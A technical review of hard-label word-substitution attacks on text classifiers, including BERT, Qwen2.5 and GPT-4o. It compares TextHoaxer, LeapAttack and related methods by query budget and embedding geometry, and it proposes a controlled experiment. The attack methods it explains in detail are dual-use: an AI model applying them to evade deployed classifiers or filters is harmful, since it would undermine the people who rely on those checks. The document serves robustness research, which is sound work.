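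PivotAttack had a higher success rate than both TextHoaxer and LeapAttack in all 40 pairings of eight classifiers with five datasets. Against BERT, it led the better of the two by 3.5 to 9.9 percentage points. The hybrid HyGloadAttack came closer, tying with PivotAttack against BERT on Yelp reviews at 9.7% and beating it on Amazon reviews by 16.3% to 15.5%.

### Other ways to learn from labels

*TextHacker* learns word weights by substituting words in a misclassified text, where changing a word often restores the original label. A replacement gains weight if the text stays misclassified and loses weight if it doesn't, and the weights guide later substitutions. With 2,000 queries against BERT on long film reviews, the weights cut the perturbation rate from 6.2% to 3.4%. TextHacker succeeded on 81.5% of these reviews, compared with 78.8% for TextHoaxer. *SGFL-Attack* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues,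 2024) also rewards and punishes substitutions according to label changes, and it stores the results of earlier queries to avoid repeating them.

*LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the original text. The attacker submits as many randomly masked copies as the text has words, then fits a linear model to the labels, with one coefficient per word. With 100 queries against BERT, LimeAttack's success rate on four classification datasets was 0.9 to 3.3 points higher than that of the better gradient attack. With a budget of 1,000 queries, ordering words by their coefficients instead of randomly raised the success rate on short film reviews from 30.1% to 39.3%. However, if every masked copy gets the original label, the linear model can't show which words matter more.

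PAT is closer to LeapAttack than its description suggests. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that mapping a gradient to a discrete word introduces errors, so PAT separately averages the vectors of the candidates that keep the text misclassified and of those that don't. The line between these two centres has the same direction as LeapAttack's gradient, as the algebra in the previous section shows. PAT differs in choosing the candidate on the misclassified side that lies closest to the centre of the failures, measured along that line. In the earlier example, PAT would choose "clearly", while LeapAttack chose the more distant "undoubtedly". This fixes LeapAttack's tendency to move away from the original word, but it uses the same kind of probes.

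### The reply from the gradient side

HQA-Attack still uses a direction in the embedding space, which it builds from real words. This direction is a gradient of semantic similarity, the same quantity that TextHoaxer follows. HQA-Attack is therefore evidence only against using queries to estimate a direction, although its ablation suggests that the direction itself adds little.

The other attacks also need labels to learn where to search. PivotAttack can use 80% of its budget for this, a larger share than LeapAttack's probes use in a typical iteration. In LBA, about 71% of the accepted texts get the original label, and the queries on those texts add nothing to the position counts. LimeAttack's coefficients are a kind of gradient, since each one estimates how the label responds to removing a word. This gradient has one coordinate per word instead of 300, which makes it easier to estimate, but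 it can't help the attacker choose between two replacements for the same word.

These tests also compare whole attacks, which differ in much more than whether they estimate a gradient. LBA filters its proposals by quality before submitting them, and PivotAttack avoids the queries that a random starting text requires. A gradient attack could do both. For example, LeapAttack could probe only candidates that would improve similarity, so that every successful probe would also be a better adversarial text. None of these papers tests such a version, so we can infer little from the size of LBA's and PivotAttack's leads about how many queries gradient estimation uses or how much it helps.

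## Whether random directions can reach every candidate word

Ye, Chen and colleagues object that TextHoaxer's virtual directions "can just be mapped to partial candidates", which would leave unused part of the space that the candidates span. They first call this a "potential problem", but later in the paper they state without qualification that TextHoaxer "can only use partial candidates".

*LeapAttack* doesn't count the candidates that TextHoaxer reaches. Its evidence is that its own attack mostly produces better texts at the number of queries where TextHoaxer converges, but the two attacks differ in much besides their probes. Later papers make other criticisms. In *PAT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues object that gradient attacks assume Gaussian perturbations, as image attacks do, although candidate words occupy only scattered points. Liu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both say the gradient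 estimates are inaccurate. No count of the words reached seems to have been published, although one could be made without any queries by drawing random vectors and recording the words they decode to. Even without a count, geometry can show when *LeapAttack*'s criticism holds.

### One cell per candidate

TextHoaxer decodes a vector to the nearest candidate word. This divides the embedding space into one cell per candidate, and every point in a cell decodes to that candidate.

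Suppose the attacker starts at the current word and takes a step of length t in the direction d, where d has length 1. Let w be the difference vector from the current word to some candidate. After the step, the squared distance to that candidate is t² − 2t(d · w) + ‖w‖². The t² is the same for all candidates, so the nearest is the one with the highest value of

t(d · w) − ½‖w‖²

The first part rewards candidates that lie in the direction of the step, and the second penalises those that are far away. The current word scores zero on both. After a short step, the penalty outweighs the reward for every other candidate, and the attacker gets the current word back. A candidate at distance D can't be the nearest until the step is longer than D/2. As steps get longer, the penalty matters less, until the first part alone determines which candidate is nearest.

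A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. The current word is at (0, 0), and its three candidates are A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0.3, 0.3). The attacker steps along the diagonal to a point (s, s), so the step length is t = s√2.

1. C becomes nearer than the current word once the attacker is more than halfway to it. C is 0.42 away, so this happens at t = 0.21.
2. C stays nearer than A as long as 2(s − 0.3)² < (s − 1)² + s², which simplifies to s < 1.025, or t < 1.45. The same limit applies to B.
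3. Beyond 1.45, A and B are equally near and both are nearer than C, so the slightest turn decides between them.

The attacker therefore gets C only for step lengths between about 0.21 and 1.45, even when stepping straight towards it. C's cell is a triangle whose farthest corner, at (1.025, 1.025), is 1.45 from the current word, so a longer step in any direction ends outside it. The table gives the share of all directions that lead to each word.

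| Step length | Current word | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 42% | 6% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 33% | 0% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Very long | 25% | 0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

An attacker who always took long steps would never try C, although C is the closest of the three candidates to the current word. With steps of 0.5, the attacker could reach only C. In both cases the virtual directions map to only some of the candidates, as Ye, Chen and colleagues suspected.

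### Words inside the hull

Long steps cannot reach C because it lies inside the triangle formed by the other three words. That triangle is their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) trains a classifier, as a defence, against perturbations within the convex hull of a word's permitted substitutions.

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the general result in *Stolen Probability*, while studying language models. To choose the next word, such a model computes a vector from the preceding text and takes its dot product with the vector of every word in the vocabulary. They showed that, whatever the text vector is, a word inside the hull scores lower than at least one word on it, so the model can never rank the inner word first. The dot product also determines which candidate is chosen after a very long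 step.

*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) extended the analysis to models that add a constant to each word's score. With these constants, some words have the highest score only in a bounded region, so reaching them depends on the input's size as well as its direction. The distance penalty in TextHoaxer's decoding has the same role as the constants, and C's triangle is one such bounded region.

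### Fifty-one words in 300 dimensions

The example depends on four words being in only two dimensions. A word can lie strictly inside the hull of others only if there are at least two more words than dimensions. In 300 dimensions that takes 302 words, but a candidate set has 51, including the original.

According to Grivas and colleagues, some rankings of the words become impossible only when the vectors have fewer dimensions than the number of words minus one. Fifty-one words need 50 dimensions, and the counter-fitted vectors have 300. Every candidate can therefore come first in some direction, whatever the step length, provided the vectors are in general position, meaning that none lies exactly in the flat space through some of the others. Trained vectors should almost always meet this condition, but counter-fitting might create an occasional exception because it pulls known synonyms towards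 the same direction, and decoding can't separate two words with identical vectors.

In practice, few models have words that can never come first, even when the vocabulary is far larger than the number of dimensions. Grivas and colleagues tested 150 public language and translation models, many with tens of thousands of words and at most 1,024 dimensions, and only 13 had such words. These words were rare and mostly noise. The researchers' exact test solves a linear programme to look for a point at which a given word comes first. It was slow for more than 1,000 words, but it could easily check a set of 51.

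If all the vectors have the same length, the conclusion holds in any number of dimensions, because the words lie on a sphere and no point on a sphere is inside the convex hull of other points on it. The counter-fitted vectors may not have equal length, but with only 51 candidates the conclusion doesn't require it.

The hull is thus very unlikely to exclude any candidate from long steps, but some candidates can still be much harder to reach than others. If C in the example is moved slightly out of the plane, to (0.3, 0.3, 0.1), it becomes a corner of the hull, and arbitrarily long steps can reach it. However, only about 1% of directions lead there, compared with 25% if the four words had equal shares. A candidate close to the average of the others may likewise have a cell that random vectors rarely hit.

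### How long a step is

Ye, Miao and colleagues don't give the variance of their random vectors, but a variance of 1 would make each step about 8.7 long. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so this looks like the case where steps are so long that distance no longer matters.

Most of the random push's length of 8.7 is at right angles to all the difference vectors between candidates, and movement in those directions does not affect which candidate is nearest. The typical push along the line to any one candidate is only about 0.5. A candidate at distance 1 needs a push of more than 0.5 along that line to become nearer than the current word, so its distance still has a large effect on how often a random push reaches it.

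In a simple model, all 51 words are exactly 1 apart, as they would be if each had length 1 and every pair had a cosine of 0.5. The attacker then gets the current word back in about 22% of draws and each of the other 50 in about 1.6%. Under these assumptions, virtual directions reach the whole candidate set, so the criticism is wrong if taken literally.

The claim would be right if the noise were much weaker. If the code scaled each random row to length 1, a step from the current word would almost never reach another candidate. With word vectors of length 1, such a step could not reach any candidate whose cosine with the current word is below 0.5.

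Both calculations assume that the attacker starts exactly at a word. After the first update, the row is usually no longer at a word. It has drifted closer to some cells and farther from others, which changes the odds of reaching each candidate. With weak noise, this drift may be the only way to reach a new word.

### How many words a few draws reach

Even when every candidate is within reach, the attacker gets only one word per position from each draw. The best case for coverage is 50 equally likely candidates. After N draws, the expected number of different words is then

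50 × (1 − (1 − 1/50)ᴺ)

The table compares this best case with two less favourable ones. The second row uses the model above, in which 22% of draws return the current word. The third row uses an invented case in which 80% of draws return one of ten candidates and the rest return one of the other forty.

| Chances of each candidate | 5 draws | 50 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 equally likely | 4.8 | 31.8 | 43.4 |
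| Equally likely, but 22% of draws return the current word | 3.8 | 27.1 | 39.5 |
| Ten candidates take 80% of draws | 4.4 | 18.7 | 25.8 |

With five draws the rows hardly differ, because drawing the same word twice is unlikely. Unequal chances matter only in longer runs, so at small query budgets the number of draws limits coverage far more than the shape of the cells does.

TextHoaxer makes one draw per position in each iteration. For a 20-word review with 1,000 queries, the 60 to 110 iterations estimated earlier would reach 35 to 45 of the 50 candidates at each position in the best case. With 50 queries, two to four iterations would reach two to four candidates. For a 152-word review with 1,000 queries, 13 to 25 iterations would reach 12 to 20 candidates.

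These figures count the words that the attacker decodes, but many of those never reach the classifier because the attacker stops inserting words once the label changes. If the label changes after eight insertions in a 20-word review and the insertion order is close to random, a given position gets its new word in only 40% of iterations. The 35 to 45 candidates per position then fall to between 19 and 29, and the two to four fall to about one.

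### The same test for LeapAttack

LeapAttack samples directly from the candidate set, so it can reach a candidate however small or distant its cell is. If it samples uniformly, every candidate has the same chance. However, the attacker submits only five of the 50 candidates at each changed position. Five random vectors reach almost as many, 4.8 on average, in the best case, where all candidates are equally likely. Over ten iterations at one position, LeapAttack submits about 33 different candidates, while 50 random vectors reach about 32 in the same best case.

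LeapAttack has the advantage that it can choose any of the 50 candidates as the replacement, including those it hasn't probed. The attacker chooses by cosine, so distance doesn't matter. In the two-dimensional example, a gradient along the diagonal has a cosine of 1 with the direction to C and 0.71 with the directions to A and B, so the attacker chooses C regardless of the gradient's length. C has the highest cosine for 12.5% of all gradient directions. A candidate inside the hull is no harder to select than one on its edge, as long as no other candidate lies in the same direction. In practice the choice may be much narrower, because with evenly spread candidates the attacker almost always picks a probe that has already worked.

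LeapAttack also leaves out the candidates at most positions. Once the attacker restores an original word, the estimated gradient at that position is zero and the word stays as it is. In a 20-word review with three words still changed, the attacker draws from three candidate sets, or 150 words out of 1,000, and doesn't try the other 850 for the rest of the attack. TextHoaxer draws a new word for every position in every iteration, so it covers far more candidates by this measure.

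This affects the total number of substitutions submitted at a small budget. With 50 queries for a 20-word review, LeapAttack can complete one full iteration, which uses 15 probes across three changed words. TextHoaxer's two to four iterations would insert 16 to 32 decoded words, assuming each probe inserts eight. TextHoaxer therefore submits at least as many substitutions, but testing them in combination gives less information about each one.

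### Four meanings of "using all candidates"

The disagreement arises partly because an attacker can "use" a candidate word in at least four senses, and the two attacks compare differently in each.

| Sense | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can sample it | Yes, at every position, if the noise is strong enough; the chances are unequal | Yes, but only at positions that are still changed |
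| The attacker queries it | One word per position per iteration, if inserted before the label changes | Five words per changed position per iteration |
| It influences the estimate | Indirectly, through the similarity of the whole probe | Directly, through its own vector, if the five labels are not all the same |
| The attacker can select it | Yes, if the updated row ends up in its cell | Yes, if it has the highest cosine with the gradient |

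Ye, Chen and colleagues move between these senses. Their remark that virtual directions map to only part of the candidates is about sampling, while their statement that TextHoaxer doesn't fully exploit all candidates for gradient estimation is about influence on the estimate. They also credit LeapAttack with using the full set of candidates to estimate the gradient, but each of its estimates uses five words per position. LeapAttack uses the full set only for selection.

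The criticism is probably wrong about sampling if the noise has variance 1, but right if the noise is weak. The released code could show which case applies. The criticism is right about queries for both attacks, including LeapAttack, because the number of queries is limited.

The criticism is most convincing about the estimate. TextHoaxer updates each row with the random vector from before decoding, so the formula never uses the decoded word's position. TextHoaxer can therefore sample all 50 candidates and still make little use of their positions. LeapAttack uses the positions of the words it tests, which would remain an advantage even if random vectors reached every candidate equally often.

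Covering more candidates isn't necessarily better. Morris and colleagues asked people to judge word pairs, then chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 for a replacement that preserves meaning. Many of a word's 50 nearest neighbours probably fall below that, so sampling them uses queries on texts that a careful attacker would reject. Guo and colleagues deliberately restrict LBA to the positions that initialisation has changed, because the search space would be too large to cover if every word could change.

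## Whether real candidates help when queries are few

Ye, Chen and colleagues argue that probing with real words makes fuller use of the candidates and so gives better adversarial texts for the same number of queries. At least five papers report results for both TextHoaxer and LeapAttack: *LeapAttack* itself, *HQA-Attack*, *LBA*, *PivotAttack* and *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026). *OASIS* looks for the best order in which to run several attacks on the same text until one succeeds, and also reports how each attack does alone.

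The table counts the comparisons in each paper. The first number in a cell is how often TextHoaxer did better, and the second is how often LeapAttack did. A dash means that the two attacks have the same success rate, or that their other scores cover different texts.

| Source | Targets | Queries | Similarity | Perturbation rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye, Chen and colleagues | BERT, five classification datasets | 750 to 1,500, about equal | 1 : 4 | 0 : 5 | – |
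| Ye, Chen and colleagues | Three classifiers, five datasets | No fixed limit | 0 : 15 | 0 : 15 | – |
| Ye, Chen and colleagues | BERT, three inference datasets | No fixed limit | 3 : 0 | 0 : 3 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Five classifiers, five datasets | 1,000 | 20 : 5 | 22 : 3 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | BERT, three inference datasets | 1,000 | 3 : 0 | 3 : 0 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Two cloud services, film reviews | 350 | 2 : 0 | 2 : 0 | – |
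| Guo and colleagues | Six classifiers, two or four datasets each | 50 to 400, by dataset | 17 : 1 | 17 : 1 | – |
| Guo and colleagues | Three classifiers, four datasets | 100 to 700, by dataset | 8 : 4 | 7 : 5 | – |
| Guo and colleagues | Three classifiers, four datasets | 150 to 1,000, by dataset | 2 : 10 | 2 : 10 | – |
| Liang and colleagues | Eight classifiers, five datasets | 100 | – | – | 2 : 38 |
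| Liang and colleagues | BERT, three inference datasets | 100 | – | – | 1 : 2 |
| Chen, Xiao and Liang | Five classifiers, four datasets | 1,000 | – | – | 9 : 11 |

Whether random vectors or real words work better varies more between papers than between classifiers or datasets. This suggests that how researchers ran and scored the attacks matters at least as much as which of the two they used.

People label the two attacks' altered texts with similar accuracy. Liu et al. and Guo et al. each asked ten volunteers to label 50 texts per attack from MR and from IMDB. The volunteers' accuracy never differed between the attacks by more than 1.7 percentage points, less than one text in 50.

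### The conflict over short film reviews

The best evidence for LeapAttack comes from Ye, Chen and colleagues, who compared it with TextHoaxer at about the number of queries TextHoaxer needed to converge against BERT. On news, with 1,400 queries each, LeapAttack reached a similarity of 68.8% and TextHoaxer 63.8%. On Yelp reviews, with 1,381 each, the scores were 77.1% and 74.6%.

LeapAttack's advantage is more consistent in the number of changed words than in similarity. With 1,500 queries each, LeapAttack changed 5.8% of the words in Yahoo questions and TextHoaxer changed 6.7%, but TextHoaxer had higher similarity (70.9% against 70.4%). The same happened on all three inference datasets. LeapAttack seems to make fewer substitutions but choose more distant words, as one would expect from an estimate that tends to point away from the original word.

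In one paper, LeapAttack reached 68.0% similarity on short film reviews after 750 queries, and TextHoaxer reached 67.3% after 800. Liu and colleagues gave both attacks 1,000 queries and reported 61.6% for LeapAttack and 67.3% for TextHoaxer. TextHoaxer's similarity against BERT differs between the two papers by at most 0.8 points on any of the five datasets, but LeapAttack scored 6.4 points lower on the film reviews in Liu and colleagues' tests despite having 250 more queries.

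Liu and colleagues may not have run the two attacks side by side. Their TextHoaxer and HLBB scores on MR, AG, Yahoo and Yelp match those of Ye, Miao and colleagues to the last digit for all three classifiers. Both attacks make random choices, so a fresh run would normally change the third decimal place. Liu and colleagues either copied the scores or reran the released code with the same random seed.

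Copying doesn't explain the gap, though. Liu and colleagues also attacked T5 and DeBERTa, two newer models with no published scores for them to copy, and LeapAttack trailed there too. On short film reviews, LeapAttack was 5.4 to 6.0 points behind TextHoaxer for all five classifiers.

Differences in the starting texts don't explain it either. In Liu and colleagues' tests against the convolutional network, random initialisation changed 39.2% of the words and left a similarity of 18.2%. The figures in *LeapAttack* are 38.9% and 18.0%. Both groups evidently measured similarity the same way and started from about equally poor texts.

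A third possibility is the extra step that Liu and colleagues describe, which removes unnecessary replacements after initialisation. They say they follow HLBB and TextHoaxer in this and don't mention LeapAttack, but LeapAttack restores original words in every iteration anyway. The step takes about 13 queries on a 20-word review, too few to matter in a budget of 1,000.

A better explanation is how each group counted queries. LeapAttack ends with about two changed words in a 20-word review, so the 100 iterations that Ye, Chen and colleagues specify would take at least 1,300 queries. Their figure of 750 must be either the number of queries after which the texts stopped improving or a count that excludes some queries, such as those for repeated texts. If it excludes some, a strict limit of 1,000 could stop the attack too early. The 750 is also presumably an average, and a strict limit cuts off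 any text that needs more than 1,000 queries, even if the average is lower.

LeapAttack's gradient seems to have contributed little in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Their similarity scores for LeapAttack against the convolutional network were only 0.6 to 2.4 points above those that Ye, Chen and colleagues reported for a version with random replacements. In Ye, Chen and colleagues' own tests, the full attack beat that version by 3.8 to 8.4 points. Fenglong Ma co-authored *TextHoaxer*, *LeapAttack* and *HQA-Attack*, so Liu and colleagues are less likely to have simply misused the code.

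Other tests on short film reviews agree with Ye, Chen and colleagues. Guo and colleagues found LeapAttack ahead at 150 queries against all three classifiers they tested at that budget, and Liang and colleagues found it ahead at 100 queries against all eight of theirs. The large deficit at 1,000 queries is the outlier, and someone needs to reproduce it with a shared query counter before researchers can rely on it.

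One of LeapAttack's few wins in *HQA-Attack*, a similarity of 89.7% against the convolutional network on IMDB reviews, is doubtful as well. TextHoaxer's IMDB scores are identical for the convolutional and recurrent networks to the third decimal place, and so are HLBB's. Someone probably entered the same scores twice. Ye, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 90.2% for TextHoaxer against the convolutional network and 89.1% against the recurrent one, so the repeated 88.8% more likely belongs to the recurrent network. TextHoaxer's correct score against the convolutional network could well be higher than LeapAttack's.

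### The crossover as budgets grow

Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence about small budgets, because they tested both attacks at three budgets and counted the queries used for initialisation. At the smallest budgets, TextHoaxer did better in 17 of 18 comparisons, including all six against the large language models LLaMA 2, Vicuna and GPT-4o. LeapAttack did better only on short film reviews with the recurrent network, where it changed 19.8% of the words and TextHoaxer changed 20.0%. At the largest budgets, LeapAttack did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, all except those on Yelp and IMDB reviews with BERT as the target.

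The next table gives the perturbation rates against BERT and the number of queries LeapAttack would need to probe every word that remained changed, at five probes per word. The number of changed words is LeapAttack's perturbation rate multiplied by the average text length.

| Dataset | Queries | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | Words LeapAttack leaves changed | Queries for one round of probes | Share of budget |
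|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 21.6% | 23.6% | 5 | 24 | 47% |
| MR | 150 | 15.8% | 14.7% | 3 | 15 | 10% |
| AG | 100 | 25.4% | 31.8% | 14 | 68 | 68% |
| AG | 300 | 17.7% | 15.8% | 7 | 34 | 11% |
| Yelp | 200 | 17.2% | 23.0% | 35 | 175 | 88% |
| Yelp | 600 | 11.3% | 12.6% | 19 | 95 | 16% |
| IMDB | 400 | 14.1% | 19.9% | 43 | 214 | 53% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 8.8% | 9.3% | 20 | 100 | 10% |

At the smallest budgets, one round of probes would use between about half and nearly nine tenths of the queries. If initialisation changes 31% of the words, as it did against the convolutional network, an attack on an IMDB review might use its budget of 400 queries as follows.

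1. The attacker changes 67 words, which takes at least 67 queries.
2. The attacker tests each of the 67 words by restoring it alone, which takes another 67.
3. The attacker restores 24 of them for good, at one query each. The total is now 158, and 43 words are still changed.
4. The attacker probes the 43 words five times each. That takes about 215 queries and brings the total to 373.
5. The attacker has 27 queries left to build a new text from the chosen words, which may need up to 43.

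LeapAttack thus uses its gradient at most once, and on a harder review it never does. TextHoaxer doesn't probe the words one by one. If it also starts its search after 158 queries and inserts 43 words per probe text, each iteration takes 44 to 86 queries, so the remaining 242 cover two to five iterations. Each iteration can produce a complete misclassified text for the attacker to keep. TextHoaxer's gradient is very inaccurate, but the method can make several attempts with the queries LeapAttack needs for one.

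With more queries, LeapAttack can restore more words, and each restored word saves five probes in every later iteration. On a short film review with 150 queries, the first iteration ends after about 38 queries, and the remaining queries cover about five more iterations. On an IMDB review with 1,000 queries, the first iteration ends after about 400, and the remaining queries cover perhaps three more. This may be why LeapAttack overtakes TextHoaxer on short reviews but not on IMDB, even though one late round of probes takes 10% of the budget in both cases. On IMDB, it still narrowed the gap from 5.7 points at 400 queries to 0.9 at 700 and 0.5 at 1,000.

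Text length matters mainly because it affects how many words have to change. The recurrent network is easier to mislead than BERT, and against it LeapAttack changed only 2.7% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about six words, with 1,000 queries. With so few changed words, a round of probes takes about 29 queries. LeapAttack overtook TextHoaxer in this case, which changed 3.4%, and also did so on IMDB against the convolutional network and on Yelp against both networks.

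Initialisation limits both attacks at the smallest budgets. Guo and colleagues found a misclassified version for 78.0% of the news texts that BERT had labelled correctly when they allowed 100 queries, and for 87.7% when they allowed 300. At 100 queries, the attacker ran out of queries on the other 22% before either method could begin. Zhu and colleagues likewise say that initialisation limits the success rate and final text quality of hard-label attacks that begin with a random misclassified text.

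LeapAttack therefore falls behind at small budgets largely because it uses so many probes, and TextHoaxer would have the same problem if it drew five random vectors for each word separately. Ye, Chen and colleagues found no clear loss of quality with three probes per word instead of five, which would cut a round on the IMDB review to about 130 queries. An attacker could also probe only a few of the changed words in each round, and could keep using real candidates with either change.

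### Success rates with a limit on changed words

The tests by Liang and colleagues seem to contradict those of Guo and colleagues. With 100 queries, LeapAttack had the higher success rate in 38 of 40 pairings of classifier and dataset. Both exceptions involved Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning. Of the 40 differences, 18 are below one percentage point, but chance alone would not produce such a consistent lead.

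The two papers measure different things. Guo and colleagues average over every text for which initialisation succeeds, so a long review with 60 changed words raises the average a lot. Liang and colleagues count successes, apparently with a limit on the share of changed words. In short film reviews, the successful texts had on average about 5% of their words changed, or one word in 18. When only one word is still changed, a LeapAttack iteration takes about seven queries, so even a budget of 100 queries covers several iterations. LeapAttack can therefore do better on the easy texts and worse on the average text.

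The size of the lead fits this explanation. LeapAttack's success rate was about 3 percentage points higher on average on the two datasets of short texts, but only 1.1 points higher on Yelp, 1.6 on Yahoo and 0.5 on Amazon. The results also conflict little at 100 queries on short film reviews, because Guo and colleagues found the two attacks almost level there against BERT, with TextHoaxer changing 16.9% of words and LeapAttack 17.0%.

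Chen, Xiao and Liang count an attack as successful only if it changes at most 10% of the words, keeps a similarity of at least 0.9 and stays within 1,000 queries. Two of the three also worked on *PivotAttack*. The table gives success rates in per cent, with TextHoaxer first and LeapAttack second.

| Classifier | SST-2 (single sentences) | AG (news) | Yahoo (questions) | Yelp (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
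| Convolutional network | 34.1 / 36.5 | 53.3 / 59.1 | 66.2 / 56.3 | 74.4 / 54.7 |
| Recurrent network | 25.6 / 29.6 | 36.6 / 36.2 | 62.2 / 51.5 | 79.1 / 70.9 |
| DistilBERT | 36.6 / 18.7 | 27.3 / 15.4 | 45.8 / 36.8 | 63.8 / 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5, not fine-tuned | 11.6 / 34.6 | 10.7 / 31.6 | 15.6 / 33.6 | 9.5 / 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 29.2 / 35.4 | 30.3 / 40.1 | 36.3 / 46.7 | 42.4 / 58.8 |

The first two rows roughly follow the pattern by length, with LeapAttack doing better on shorter texts and TextHoaxer on longer ones. The other rows don't follow this pattern. TextHoaxer does better on every dataset against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and LeapAttack does better on every dataset against Qwen2.5.

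The similarity limit might explain the DistilBERT results, since TextHoaxer penalises distant replacements and LeapAttack doesn't. But the same limit applies to Qwen2.5, where TextHoaxer does far worse. Comparing the two papers makes the results harder to explain. On single sentences with DistilBERT, Liang and colleagues found success rates of 25.9% for LeapAttack and 20.0% for TextHoaxer with 100 queries. In the other paper, with 1,000 queries, LeapAttack's rate is lower and TextHoaxer's is higher. On Yelp reviews with the untuned Qwen2.5, the two attacks were 1.4 points apart at 100 queries and 22.7 points apart at 1,000.

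The size of the budget also makes the single-sentence results less informative about directions. For a sentence of 10 to 19 words, the 10% limit allows one changed word. With 50 candidates for each word, there are at most 950 possible texts, so an attacker could submit all of them within 1,000 queries, without a gradient or any other search method. Against DistilBERT, HQA-Attack succeeded on 43.8% of these sentences and LeapAttack on 18.7%, so LeapAttack probably missed many texts that trying every option would have found.

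### What else differs between the two attacks

Even if the results of all five papers agreed, they would not show whether real candidates make better probes than random vectors, because the two attacks differ in at least four other ways.

- **Objective.** TextHoaxer follows an estimated gradient of semantic similarity. LeapAttack follows an estimated gradient of the classifier's margin.
- **Update rule.** TextHoaxer adds each estimate to a matrix that carries over to the next iteration. LeapAttack uses each estimate once and discards it.
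- **Restoration.** LeapAttack restores original words in every iteration. TextHoaxer's published loop relies on penalties and early stopping instead.
- **Decoding.** TextHoaxer picks the candidate nearest to a point in the embedding space, while LeapAttack picks the candidate whose direction has the highest cosine with the gradient.

Restoration alone could account for LeapAttack's lead. When Ye, Chen and colleagues removed it, LeapAttack still probed with real candidates but did worse than TextHoaxer against the convolutional network on all five datasets, in both similarity and words changed. The gap was widest on Yelp reviews, where LeapAttack's similarity was 21.9 points lower. A version that restored words but chose replacements at random also did worse than TextHoaxer on all five datasets, though the gaps were smaller on all but short film reviews. LeapAttack therefore needs both parts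 to beat TextHoaxer. No one seems to have tested TextHoaxer with LeapAttack's restoring step in every iteration.

Liu and colleagues showed that improving the restoring step can change which attack ranks higher. With 1,000 queries against the convolutional network, their improved step moved LeapAttack's similarity from 1.9 points below TextHoaxer's to 0.9 above on news, and from 1.2 below to 0.2 above on Yelp reviews.

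The rule for choosing a word matters too. *PAT* keeps LeapAttack's real-word probes but gives priority to candidates close to those that failed. It reports better similarity and perturbation rates than earlier attacks on five datasets. If part of that gain comes from the new rule, two attacks can get different results from the same kind of probe.

### The missing experiment

A fair test would use a single attack and change only the source of its directions. LeapAttack's loop is easier to adapt because it already tests one position at a time. Comparing four versions would help distinguish between the possible explanations.

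| Version | How the attacker picks the probe words | Vector used in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Random draws from the candidate set | From the current word to the probe word |
| Virtual | Random vectors, decoded to the nearest candidate | The random vector |
| Mixed | Random vectors, decoded to the nearest candidate | From the current word to the probe word |
| Control | Random draws from the candidate set | None: the attacker picks a successful probe at random |

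Comparing the real and mixed versions would test whether it matters that random vectors reach some candidates more often than others. The mixed and virtual versions submit the same kinds of words, so comparing them would show what the attacker loses when the vector doesn't match the submitted word. The control would show whether the estimated direction helps beyond the list of words that have already worked.

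All four versions should start from the same misclassified text and use the same candidate sets, restoring procedure and rule for building the next text. Each version should have the same query limit, which should include the queries used for initialisation. When a random vector decodes to the current word, the attacker already knows the label and can draw again without a query. The researchers would also have to try several strengths of random noise and report them, because weak noise would make the virtual version fail for a trivial reason.

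The researchers would then test whether using more of the candidates helps when queries are few by varying the number of probes per word, for example from one to ten, at each budget. More probes give a better estimate but leave fewer queries to act on it, so the best number probably rises with the budget. With 50 queries on a 20-word review, the attacker completes about one round, so the versions can differ only in the choice of about three words. A large difference at that budget would be surprising.

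The experiment would take little computation. Smaller budgets need no extra runs, because the researchers can record the best text after 50, 100 and 150 queries of the same run. Running the four versions on 500 texts from each of the four datasets, with the largest budgets Guo and colleagues used, would take about 4.1 million classifier calls for each number of probes tested, all on the researchers' own machines. If the difference in similarity between two versions has a standard deviation of 10 points across texts, its average over 500 texts has a standard error of about 0.45 points. That is precise enough to detect a difference of one or two points, about the size of the gaps Guo and colleagues found between TextHoaxer and LeapAttack on short film reviews.

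## What the reported scores say about robustness

A better score for an attack can show that a classifier is less robust than earlier tests suggested. A classifier isn't robust on a text if it misclassifies even one acceptable version of the text, however hard that version is to find. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on robustness, and a stronger attack lowers that limit. If an attack changes 6% of the words where earlier ones changed 10%, misclassified texts lie closer to the originals than the earlier attacks had shown.

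How much the scores show about robustness depends on which altered texts count as acceptable. Under a loose rule, the attacker can change the label by changing the meaning, and the new label may then be correct. A lower query count is also weak evidence about the classifier, because the misclassified texts exist whether an attacker finds them in 50 queries or 5,000. The count measures how efficient the search is, which matters to an operator who limits queries.

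### How the rule for success changes the result

Most hard-label papers count any changed label as a success. By that rule, random initialisation alone lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews (MR) from 85.0% to 1.0% in tests by Ye, Chen and colleagues, and every attack shares this figure. On news, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 2.8%. Almost every text therefore has a misclassified version that can be built from its candidate words, but often no reader would accept that version as a paraphrase.

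The table shows how much the success rate against BERT on MR depends on the rule. TextFooler is a score-based attack.

| Attack | What counts as a success | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | Any changed label | No fixed limit | 99% |
| Random initialisation | Any changed label | 50 | 91% |
| Eight hard-label attacks | Changed label, apparently with a cap on changed words | 100 | 36% to 48% |
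| TextFooler, usual limits | Word similarity of at least 0.5, sentence similarity of at least about 0.88 | No fixed limit | 87% |
| TextFooler, strict limits | Word similarity of at least 0.9, sentence similarity of at least 0.98, no new grammatical errors | No fixed limit | 11% |

The first row follows from the accuracies above. The second comes from Guo and colleagues, the third from Liang and colleagues, and the last two from Morris and colleagues.

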